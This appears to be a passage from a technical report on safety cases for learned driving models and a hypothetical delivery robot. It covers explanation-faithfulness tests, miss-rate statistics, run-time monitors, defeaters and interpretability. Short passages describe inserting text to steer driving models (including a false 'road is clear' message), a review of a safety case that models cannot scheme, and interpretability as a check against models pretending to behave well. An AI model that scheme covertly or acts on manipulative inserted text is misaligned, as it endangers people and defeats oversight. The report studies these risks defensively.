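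The alarm cannot yet run in a car because it needs a clean copy of each foggy image for comparison, which a car does not have. The paper suggests comparing explanations across successive frames, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations, but reports no test of either. The model also needed 8 to 15 seconds per frame, and the altered clips did not show how a bad trajectory would change later frames. The method is already useful during development for finding triggering conditions. Errors rose most in clips with stop signals (by up to 0.36 m) and clips where the car followed another vehicle (by up to 0.34 m).

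### Changing the words and watching the car

Editing a model's explanation while keeping the images fixed directly tests whether the explanation influences the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They either replaced the stated decision with a different one or deleted the text. Since any new wording might disturb a model, they subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the original text. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the trajectory could move. The distances below are averages per point.

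| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Trajectory on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.)

AutoVLA nearly always went to the side named in its reasoning text, and did so in 187 of 202 cases on the other set of scenes. But deleting the text had more effect than contradicting it, so this agreement does not show that the trajectory depends on what the text says. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a change of meaning, but its trajectory ended on the stated side less than half the time. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because its text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and the car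 may have returned to its lane or followed a bend by the end of the trajectory.

The team also edited the camera images to erase the object each explanation had named. The new explanations no longer mentioned it, which is encouraging, but the new trajectory did not always follow the manoeuvre they described. The paper gives examples of this but not its frequency.

An Uber team reached similar conclusions in the CARLA driving simulator. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION's text agreed with its speed changes in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. They then inserted a text that made the car plan a shorter path. The same text with its words shuffled had practically the same effect, and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. ORION's text influences the trajectory, but its meaning does not seem to matter.

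Alpamayo-1.5 behaved very differently. The team repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead while the vehicle drove on an empty road, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20.1 m behind its normal position. Nguyen and colleagues call this influence strong, whereas Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. Manalu and colleagues compare it with the effect of blanking every camera, which is an extreme change. The simulated images were unlike the model's training data, which may have made it rely more on the text, and the Uber team treats its effect sizes as upper bounds.

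One result comes close to testing whether successful driving depends on the text. On a simulated suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck in all four trials. When the team replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time. For a safety case, this is evidence of faithfulness but also a reason for caution, because text that can get a stuck car moving might also make a car drive on when it should stop. To test this, the team inserted "road is clear" into the text when there were real obstacles ahead, and found that the text's influence depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was.

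### The safety case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that uses a camera, accepts instructions and comments on its driving. The safety case states as context that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator. The team began with a hazard analysis of five system functions: processing camera information, reaching the destination, providing commentary on the driving scenario, aligning the action space, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They considered how each function could fail in nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing, and turned the functions into goals in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

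The paper argues in detail for only two goals, that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. It describes no evidence for the commentary function and leaves argument patterns for explainability to future work. An assessor could therefore accept that SimLingo produces commentary, but not that the commentary is correct or explains the driving.

The safety case also needs to establish why the commentary matters for safety, because the evidence needed depends on how the commentary is used. If a passenger merely listens to it, a wrong comment does not affect how the car drives. A wrong comment can affect safety if somebody relies on the commentary to decide when to intervene, or if the car's trajectory depends on it.

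| Use of the commentary | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Informing passengers | It describes the scene correctly | Error rates on labelled scenes, including people it fails to mention |
| Alerting an operator or run-time monitor | It changes when the car overlooks a hazard, early enough for a response | Missed and false alarms in each operating condition, without a clean reference image; response times |
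| Investigating an incident | The stated reason influenced the action | Edited text compared with a paraphrase; removal of the named object from the images |
| Guiding the car | Safe driving depends on the text, and the text is reliable | Unsafe actions after false text; repairs after correct text; error rates in each operating condition |

SimLingo's developers would have to run these tests on SimLingo itself. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 gave nearly opposite results on the same driving clips, so evidence from one model cannot replace tests of another. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture and differ mainly in their final training, yet deleting the text moved one model's trajectory by 0.22 m and the other's by 0.01 m. Retraining SimLingo could therefore change how useful its commentary is as evidence, so the developers would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

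## Calculating what concept tests and run-time checks add

A developer who has shown what a concept means and that it affects the robot's actions still has to show how often the robot will fail. The strictest version of the delivery robot, with four yes/no concepts and no side channel, is simple enough to work through by hand. The inputs to the calculation below are illustrative.

Suppose the target is at most one missed person in 10,000 encounters. An encounter begins when a person enters the robot's path, and it counts as a miss if "person in path" stays at "no" until the robot can no longer stop in time. Whether this target is strict enough depends on how many encounters the robots have. A robot that meets 50 people a day has 18,250 encounters a year, so a fleet of 100 would miss about 180 people a year at the target rate. If one miss in 20 ends in contact, the fleet would hit about nine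 people a year. Dong and colleagues recommend starting instead from a tolerable risk for the whole system and using fault trees to derive targets for its learned components.

### How many encounters a test needs

If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

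(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Ten robots with 50 encounters a day each would reach that number in 60 days. One miss raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, and two raise it to about 63,000. If the developer repairs the predictor after a miss, the count has to restart, because the earlier encounters tested a different predictor.

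The robot also has to be much better than its target to pass. With a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies the same rule to fatal accidents caused by a self-driving car's perception. Even under the paper's most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames, which would cost 1.16 trillion euros to label. The delivery robot's test is feasible only because it counts misses, which are far more common than deaths.

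With the concept layer, the decision head needs no statistical test, because an engineer has already checked all sixteen rows of its table. The whole error allowance can therefore go to the predictor, the timing and the brakes. The layer does not reduce the 30,000 recordings needed, since a developer could replay the same recordings through a network that maps pixels directly to wheel commands and count how often it fails to command a stop.

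Earlier evidence can reduce the number of encounters if an assessor accepts it as a starting point. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a partial prior belief about the failure rate and then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it. Suppose the assessor is already 80% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, the other 20% of the belief sits just above the target of 1 in 10,000. After n encounters without a miss, confidence that the robot meets its target is at least

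0.8 · (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.8 · (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.2 · (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

With an initial confidence of 80%, confidence reaches 95% after about 17,300 encounters. With an initial confidence of 50%, it takes about 32,700, so the prior belief does not reduce the number of encounters needed. A verified decision head is a poor reason for choosing 80%, because the misses come from the predictor. Evidence that the predictor responds to people and not to their surroundings would be a better reason, but there is no established way to convert such evidence into a percentage.

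### Correlated samples, wrong labels and a changed ODD

The most common way to overstate the sample size is to count frames instead of encounters. A person in view for three seconds at ten frames a second produces 30 frames but only one encounter. If 30,000 frames come from 1,000 encounters, the bound is 3 in 1,000, thirty times weaker than the 3 in 30,000 obtained by counting frames. Gottschalk and colleagues count one useful frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven, which they call an ad hoc assumption. For the delivery robot, that would be one useful frame in every 6 to 60.

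Encounters can be correlated too. Suppose the 30,000 encounters involve 3,000 residents who each meet the robot ten times. If the predictor either always or never misses a given resident, perhaps because of a dark coat, the test contains only 3,000 independent cases and the bound is 1 in 1,000. For weaker correlation, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of encounters per person and r is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and r = 0.2, the 30,000 encounters count as about 10,700 independent ones, and the bound becomes 2.8 in 10,000. A test without misses provides no data for estimating r, so the developer has to justify a value from other tests or recruit more people.

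Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they ask for further studies, preferably conservative ones. A robot-arm experiment gives some reason for caution. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) estimated the downside of acting on a monitor's alarms in simulated tasks, many of which were variants of the same ten. Allowing for this grouping made the 95% interval 2.3 times as wide.

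Labelling errors matter most when labellers and predictors struggle with the same images. If a labeller and the predictor both overlook a person in deep shadow, the test records a correct "no". If labellers overlook half of the people the predictor misses, the bound doubles to 2 in 10,000. The overlap may be larger if the developer uses the predictor to propose labels. Labelling a person who isn't there does less damage because it produces an apparent miss that somebody will check. A second sensor or a record of where test participants walked can reveal people whom labellers overlooked.

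The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 encounters took place at dusk. Those 300 alone support a bound of only 1 in 100 for dusk. If winter deliveries raise the share of dusk encounters to 20%, the overall miss rate could be 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 in 1,000, which is twenty times the original bound but still consistent with the test results. The developer should therefore set a minimum number of encounters for each important condition. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the pattern of use a major challenge for every argument based on field testing.

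### Adding a run-time monitor

Suppose testing gives a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the target. The developer can improve the predictor or add a run-time monitor, which watches the robot in operation and can start a safe response. If the monitor catches 90% of misses regardless of their cause, the remaining miss rate is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

That calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well on the encounters the predictor gets wrong. Suppose instead that 30% of misses have a cause that also disables the monitor, and that it catches 90% of the rest:

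0.001 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.00037, or 3.7 in 10,000

A better monitor would barely help, as these combined miss rates per 10,000 encounters show.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Monitor catches 90% of the rest | Monitor catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Even the 99% monitor meets the target only if common causes account for no more than about 9% of misses.

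A monitor that reads only the four concept values shares nearly every cause of failure with the system it monitors. When the predictor misses a person on an otherwise empty pavement, the layer outputs four "no" values, as it does when nobody is there. A rule about valid combinations cannot tell the two cases apart, just as the traffic-sign rules could not catch the missed Roadwork sign. A check over time can do a little more, such as flagging a person who disappears between two frames. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) proposes such checks on an object's history, size and speed, but they don't help with a person the predictor never detected.

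Scores from inside the predictor have a similar weakness. The concept layer and any monitor attached to the network's internal features both depend on the encoder, which produces those features from camera images. If low sun washes a person out of the image, both receive features that contain no person. The decision head can't correct the error, because in a strict bottleneck its only input is the concept values.

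### What a separate network or sensor changes

Training a second network seems an obvious way to avoid common causes. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with small networks that classified handwritten letters and everyday images. For two networks with the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is approximately

p(both) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two independent networks that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would both miss 1 in a million. With ρ = 0.6, both would miss about 6 in 10,000.

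The correlations were 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for everyday images when the networks were trained on the same data. Separate training data lowered them to about 0.58 and 0.65, while a different architecture made almost no difference. When the team gave five networks different views of three-dimensional digits, the average correlation was about 0.25. These are toy tasks with error rates of roughly 8% to 34%, so the figures may not apply to a predictor that misses 1 person in 1,000, but they are a good reason not to assume independence by default.

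A separate sensor can remove common causes of failure that a separate network cannot. The delivery robot's predictor uses both the camera and the range sensor. A few lines of conventional code could read the range sensor directly and command a stop for any obstacle within two metres. This check bypasses the encoder, so low sun in the camera would not affect it. A faulty range sensor would still affect both the predictor and the check, unless the developer fits a second one. Even with a second range sensor, power failures, wrong calibration and heavy rain could remain common causes.

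The developer has to measure how much the separation helps. If the predictor misses 1 in 1,000 encounters, a test with 30,000 encounters yields about 30 misses. If the monitor catches 19 of those 30, its measured detection rate is 63%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 80%. The combined miss rate could then be from about 2 to 5.6 in 10,000, even if the predictor's own rate were known exactly. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving two systems fail almost independently takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

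### A monitor architecture for the robot

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, provide a safety-case template for a learned component with a monitor. The developer argues that the component has the required property, that guards detect when it leaves its safe region, and that a recovery action then works in time. The developer must also justify combining these parts of the argument. The delivery robot could use the template's three kinds of guard as follows.

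| Guard | What it checks on the robot | Causes it shares with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Light level, sun angle and rain, from separate instruments | Few, but it can only act on conditions that somebody listed |
| Health | Unstable concept scores or unusual activity inside the predictor | Camera and encoder |
| Behaviour | A "drive on" command while the range sensor reports an obstacle | Range sensor, power and calibration |

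The environment guard can remove a common cause without detecting people. If low sun accounts for two-thirds of the misses with a common cause, keeping the robot parked when the sun is low reduces the combined rate from 3.7 to about 1.7 in 10,000. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build a more flexible version for an automated parking system, which feeds measured light, fog, rain and speed into a probabilistic model that estimates how much to trust the object detector at that moment. They also learn the limits of safe operation from simulation. An engineer should review such limits before using them. For example, one learned rule puts the car outside its operating conditions when its own lights are brighter than about 60 lux and the sun angle is small, which is hard to explain physically.

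Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because the guards need more assurance than the component they check. One defeater they list is insufficient independence between sensor and guard, which they suggest addressing with different types of input data, a separate computer, or an explicit allowance for the remaining dependence, as in the 30% calculation. The experiments in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) support combining several guards, since a hierarchy of specialised detectors allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector.

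### Measured detection rates

The assumed 90% is optimistic compared with the best direct evidence on missed people. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) built a monitor from readable parts. If a network finds a head, hand or foot outside every detected person, the monitor warns that the system has missed somebody. They compared it with a second person detector on two public photograph collections, using three network designs.

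| Monitor | Images with a missed person that it flagged | Other images that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 3–23% | 0.3–5% |
| Separate body-part detector | 33–44% | 3–8% |
| One network trained on people and body parts | 45–52% | 3–9% |

Looking for parts worked much better than giving a second network the same task. The single network that produced both kinds of output had the highest detection rates, so a monitor that shares an encoder can still be useful. However, that network used a different person detector, so the comparison is not exact. All the monitors also used the same photograph, so none could recover a person hidden by glare. If the delivery robot's monitor caught 40% of misses, 6 in 10,000 would remain.

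Some other plausibility checks target phantom detections rather than missed objects. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022) describes a checker that runs alongside a detector and rejects implausible cars the detector reports. It reduces phantom detections but cannot find a car that the detector missed.

Reported figures for robot-arm monitors are much higher. The system in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* learns how named internal features behave in successful runs and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. In simulation with π0.5, it detected 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the internal values, without names, detected 95% with twice the false alarms. On a real robot that had to put a pot and lid on a stove, the best version detected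 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. With only 11 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 39% to 94%.

These figures are for unfinished tasks, such as a lid left off a pot. In simulation, the alarm typically came ten steps after the failure began, which may be early enough to save a cooking task but too late to avoid hitting a person. Such scores also need examining because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that every failure in their data ended in a timeout, so counting elapsed steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. When they scored one real monitor only on the early part of each run, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

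### False alarms and stopping time

The delivery robot processes ten frames a second for eight hours a day, or 288,000 frames. A monitor that gives a false alarm in 0.1% of them would stop the robot 288 times a day. With 50 encounters a day and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the predictor misses someone about once every 20 days. If the monitor catches 90% of those misses, it would give roughly 6,400 false alarms for each miss it catches. The developer can require three alarms in a row before the robot stops, but this delays the stop, and errors in successive frames are often correlated.

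Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a monitor can give before acting on its alarms is worse than ignoring them. In their main tests, the penalty for stopping and resetting the arm was ten times that of a typical successful run. Even for a monitor that detects every failure immediately, the limit was false alarms in only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. For one real monitor, which detected 88% of failures, the limit was 1.0%, but its false-alarm rate was 7.3%. The developer had set its threshold for a 5% rate, so an assessor should ask for the rate on new data.

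They count lost time and resets, but not injuries. Suppose the delivery robot's developer considers one avoided miss worth 10,000 unnecessary stops. A monitor that lowers the miss rate from 10 to 3.7 in 10,000 would then justify up to 6.3 unnecessary stops per encounter, or 315 a day. The 288 false alarms would fall just within that limit. But people may tire of the robot and switch the monitor off, and a robot that stops halfway across a road creates a new hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues include guards that intervene too often among their defeaters for this reason.

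An alarm also has to leave time to stop. At 6 km/h the robot covers 1.67 metres a second, and with a deceleration of 2 m/s² its braking distance is

v² / 2a = 1.67² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.7 m

If a person is two metres ahead, the robot can travel for about 0.78 seconds, covering 1.3 metres, before it must brake. Waiting for three frames uses 0.3 seconds of that time, and the brakes may need another 0.1 seconds. If a third of the monitor's detections come after the deadline, its useful detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, and the combined miss rate rises to 0.001 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 5.8 in 10,000.

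Average detection times can hide late alarms. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the measure as the mean time to an alarm in failed runs that had one, which leaves out failures the monitor never detected. For a safety case, the developer should report the share of all misses that trigger an alarm before the deadline.

How the robot responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed runs from saved moments to test whether the arm could still finish its task. Under their main criterion, 14 of 66 failures were recoverable at some point if the policy continued. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised this to 34. In another setting, the same movement reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. The delivery robot's developer should therefore test stopping, slowing and moving aside separately in the places where the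 robot will use them.

### What an incident log can show

Suppose the robot hits a pedestrian at dusk, and the log contains these entries.

| Time before contact | Score for "person in path" | Head's command | Range guard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.41 | Drive on | Clear | 1.7 m/s |
| 0.9 s | 0.44 | Drive on | Clear | 1.7 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.38 | Drive on | Obstacle | 1.7 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.47 | Drive on | Stop command sent | 1.7 m/s |
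| 0 s | 0.46 | Drive on | Stop command active | 1.5 m/s |

The score never reached the 0.5 threshold, so the head followed its table correctly. The guard reported an obstacle only half a second before contact, and the brakes had begun to work by the time contact occurred. An investigator can therefore rule out the head and concentrate on the predictor and the guard. The entries don't show whether the person was visible to the camera, why the scores were low, or whether the person stepped in from the side too late for any robot to stop.

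Logs of features found inside a trained network call for more caution. In the *Sparse Internal Features* study, a language model wrote a short diagnosis from the record of named features. For OpenVLA, 85–89% of the language model's answers about things like grasping agreed with the record, but it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A mechanical rule that read the same record did about as well, so the recorded concepts were the limitation. On the real stove task, the diagnosis was right for 3 of 8 failures. Features for holding the lid had fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it.

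If a feature never became active, the study sensibly limits the diagnosis to the statement that the policy did not represent the concept. For the delivery robot, an investigator should likewise write "the predictor did not report a person", not "nobody was in the path". Forcing a feature on can also have the opposite of the expected effect. When the researchers did this with a π0.5 feature associated with movement in one direction, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%.

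To investigate causes, the developer has to store more than the concept values. Any legal recording duty sets only a minimum.

| Field | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Camera and range data from before and after the event | Check whether a person was present and visible |
| Concept scores, thresholds and yes/no values | Distinguish a near-threshold miss from a confident one |
| Head's command, guard outputs and final brake command | Find which part ordered or failed to order the stop |
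| Measured speed and brake response | Separate a late command from weak brakes |
| Light, rain, location and sensor status | Look for a triggering condition |
| Versions of the model, code, thresholds and calibration | Rerun the software that was actually in use |
| Time stamps from one clock, with dropped frames marked | Put events in the right order |

Sensor data take up most of the space. At one megabyte per image, a full day would need 288 gigabytes, while a clip that starts 30 seconds before an event and ends 10 seconds after would need 400 megabytes. The robot can keep a rolling buffer and save it after a collision, a guard alarm, hard braking or a report from a bystander. It should also save clips at random times. If the predictor and guards all miss a person who steps aside, no alarm will trigger a recording, so only a random clip could reveal the failure.

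With the original inputs, an investigator can repeat the decision and change one thing at a time, for example by reducing the glare to see whether the score rises above 0.5. This works only if the replay is exact. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reproduced the recorded movement in all 3,000 of their simulated replays, but a stricter test found a mismatch in how some replays handled sensor noise. Before deployment, the delivery robot's developer should likewise replay saved clips and confirm that they produce the same concept scores and commands as they did on the pavement.

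## Reviewing the case and weighing interpretability against other evidence

An assessor must judge the delivery robot's safety case before any incident has occurred. The file contains the sixteen-row table, the concept tests, the failure rates and the results of ordinary driving tests. The assessor needs a way to record what is still in doubt, and must decide how much the concept evidence adds to the driving tests.

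### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a method for building and assessing safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which requires that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the verdict. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record such doubts.

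An assessor can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a defeater with its own argument, called a subcase. If the subcase confirms the defeater, the developer must change the safety case, and possibly the robot, unless the flaw is insignificant enough to accept as a residual risk. If the subcase refutes the defeater, the defeater and subcase can stay in the file as comments for later readers. Until somebody resolves the defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

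The software for Assurance 2.0 treats each reasoning step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a safety case with no defeaters, because perhaps nobody looked for any. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving and lists confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining weaknesses.

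Developers also tend to document defeaters poorly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for a good record, grouped under six questions. A card for the delivery robot might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | "Person in path" may respond to parked cars instead of people |
| When? | Found in predictor version 2.1, before release, during a review of the test recordings |
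| Who? | An outside reviewer with experience in computer vision |
| Why does it matter? | Most people in the recordings stand near parked cars, so the robot might miss someone on an empty pavement |
| Where? | The concept predictor, on pavements without parked cars |
| How will the developer resolve it? | Test scenes with and without cars; record the remaining risk; repeat after retraining. Status: open |

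*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme, or covertly pursue their own goals. DeepMind had itself listed important defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) but maintained that its safety case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the residual risk while defeaters remain unmitigated. They also recommended that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's opinion.

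### Putting a number on confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, estimate confidence only after the assessor has checked the logic and resolved the defeaters. Confidence is the assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. If two independent pieces of evidence support the same claim, the assessor multiplies the doubts:

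doubt(claim) = doubt(A) × doubt(B)

Suppose driving tests make the assessor 95% confident that the robot stops in time for people, and the concept evidence alone would give 90% confidence. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent, the combined confidence is 0.995 × 0.9 = 89.55%, which is lower than the 95% from driving tests alone. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same figures for two kinds of software check and conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in independence is low.

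If one piece of evidence covers only concerns that another already covers, the combined confidence is simply the higher of the two. This could easily happen with the delivery robot if the developer measures concept accuracy on the same 30,000 encounters as the driving tests. When the predictor misses a person, the robot will usually also fail to stop in the driving tests, so the accuracy figure adds almost nothing. Scenes in which the developer changes the person but not the surroundings can add more, because they address a concern that the recordings do not cover.

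When pieces of evidence cover separate conditions, the method weights each piece by its condition's share of the risk. If the assessor is 95% confident in daylight, which carries 70% of the risk, and 60% confident at dusk, which carries the other 30%, the overall figure is 84.5%. The assessor should also look at the dusk figure separately.

Older versions of the method multiplied confidences or added doubts at every step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both calculations to a fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% in each component. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these calculations for general use, because the calculated confidence falls as the argument gains levels and hardly reflects the argument's structure. Barrett and colleagues still found that the safety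 case improved when they made the estimates. The figures are more useful for comparing two arguments, or for finding the weakest part of one, than for measuring safety.

### Reviewing "it stops because it detects the person"

Suppose the developer of the strict delivery robot, which now has the separate range-sensor check, claims that "it stops because it detects the person". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give reasons why the claim may be false, from undermining defeaters, which give reasons why the evidence may be unreliable, and undercutting defeaters, which give reasons why the conclusion may not follow. The assessor could raise five defeaters against the developer's claim.

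| Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would answer it | Claim that survives without this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another concept, the range guard or leaked information may cause the stop | Undercutting | Audit of every path to the brakes; separate logs for the head and the guard; leakage tests | The head commands a stop whenever "person in path" is "yes" |
| The predictor may respond to the surroundings | Undercutting | Paired scenes that change only the person or only the surroundings | The robot stops when the predictor reports a person, whatever caused the report |
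| Labellers may have overlooked the same people as the predictor | Undermining | A second sensor, or test participants whose positions the developer recorded | The predictor agrees with the labellers at the measured rate |
| The robot may miss people at dusk or react too late | Rebutting | Miss rates and stopping times at dusk | In daylight, the robot stops because it detects the person |
| The developer may have retrained the predictor since the tests | Undermining | Matching version records, or repeated tests | The tested version stopped because it detected the person |

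The surviving claims assume that the evidence has answered the other four defeaters. If the developer answers none of them, the only claim left is the property of the sixteen rows, that the head commands a stop whenever it receives "yes" for "person in path". That claim is true and useful, but it doesn't establish that the robot will stop when a person is actually in its path.

The developer could investigate the first two defeaters by replaying 400 recorded stops with the person removed from both the camera and the range data. Suppose the robot's software drives on in 340 scenes and still stops in 60. The logs show that, in those 60 scenes, the range guard reported another obstacle in 36, "vehicle crossing" was "yes" in 10, and "person in path" stayed at "yes" in 14.

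In the 340 scenes, removing the person prevented the stop, which is what "because" should mean here. In 46 scenes, the robot had another reason to stop, which is good for safety but doesn't support the claim. The last 14 confirm the second defeater, since the predictor still indicated a person after the person had been removed. The extra stops may be harmless, but before restoring the original claim, the developer has to insert people into scenes without parked cars and compare the miss rates.

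The developer could have found the 340 scenes with any robot, because finding them requires only the final command. The concept values helped to sort the other 60. For this claim, the layer mainly helps diagnose the exceptions.

### The argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin takes the strongest position in favour of interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* (2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. An assessor therefore can't know whether the explanation holds for the case at hand. Rudin also argues that interpretable models usually don't have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier offences, simple models often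 predict as well as complex ones.

The usual reply is that a robot starts from pixels and range readings, which individually have no such meaning. Readability also reduced accuracy in the traffic-sign study, and Dolgov's objection to any fixed list of variables applies here too. A concept bottleneck needs a black box to produce its concepts.

Rudin's argument is stronger for the delivery robot's decision head than for its predictor. The decision head has four meaningful inputs, so there is little reason to use a network that nobody can read. The other side has a good point about the predictor, because no simple model is known to recognise people as reliably as a deep network.

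### The argument for tests and service records

Others hold that an assessor should judge a robot by what it does. People care about whether a robot hits them, which tests and service records measure directly. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. It estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result, based on a comparison of its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets. An explanation of a single braking decision could not provide comparable evidence about injuries.

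A service record, however, exists only after people have been exposed to the risk, so a new robot has none. Even a long record provides little evidence about very rare events. If a particular kind of accident never occurred in 270 million miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate would still be about one per 90 million miles. The record also comes from earlier software and from places where the vehicle has already driven, so the developer needs a reason to expect the same results with new software or in new places.

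Evidence about causes can provide that reason. A robot that responds to people is more likely to work in a new street than one that responds to parked cars. But defenders of testing can point out, apparently correctly, that the 400 edited scenes were themselves a behavioural test. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Controlled experiments can establish much of what an assessor wants to know about causes, while readable internal values make it easier to choose the experiments and locate a fault.

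### Clymer's ratings, and what has changed since

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rates sixteen arguments that a developer could use to show that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The ratings include practicality, which is whether the developer could make the argument soon, and maximum strength, which is how much confidence the argument could ever provide. Two of the sixteen arguments involve interpretability.

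| Use of interpretability | Practicality | Maximum strength |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system's internal reasoning and stop dangerous plans | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Show that the system is not merely pretending to behave well | Weak to moderate | Moderate |

(A summary box rates the monitoring argument's practicality simply as "weak".)

Both the monitoring argument and the delivery robot's argument have to rule something out. The monitoring argument requires that no dangerous reasoning takes place anywhere in the model, but the tools may lack the resolution to find it. Probes showed that a concept was present but gave only an unclear picture of the model's reasoning. The delivery robot's claim is easier to support because it concerns one named value and the strict design makes every input to the head visible. The ratings therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a concept bottleneck.

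Since 2024, researchers have moved from finding concepts to changing them inside working robots. Some of these changes altered a robot's movements as expected, which makes arguments about individual features more practical. There has been less progress in showing that the features are complete, since a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a policy's hidden state almost perfectly and still lose information the robot needs to act.

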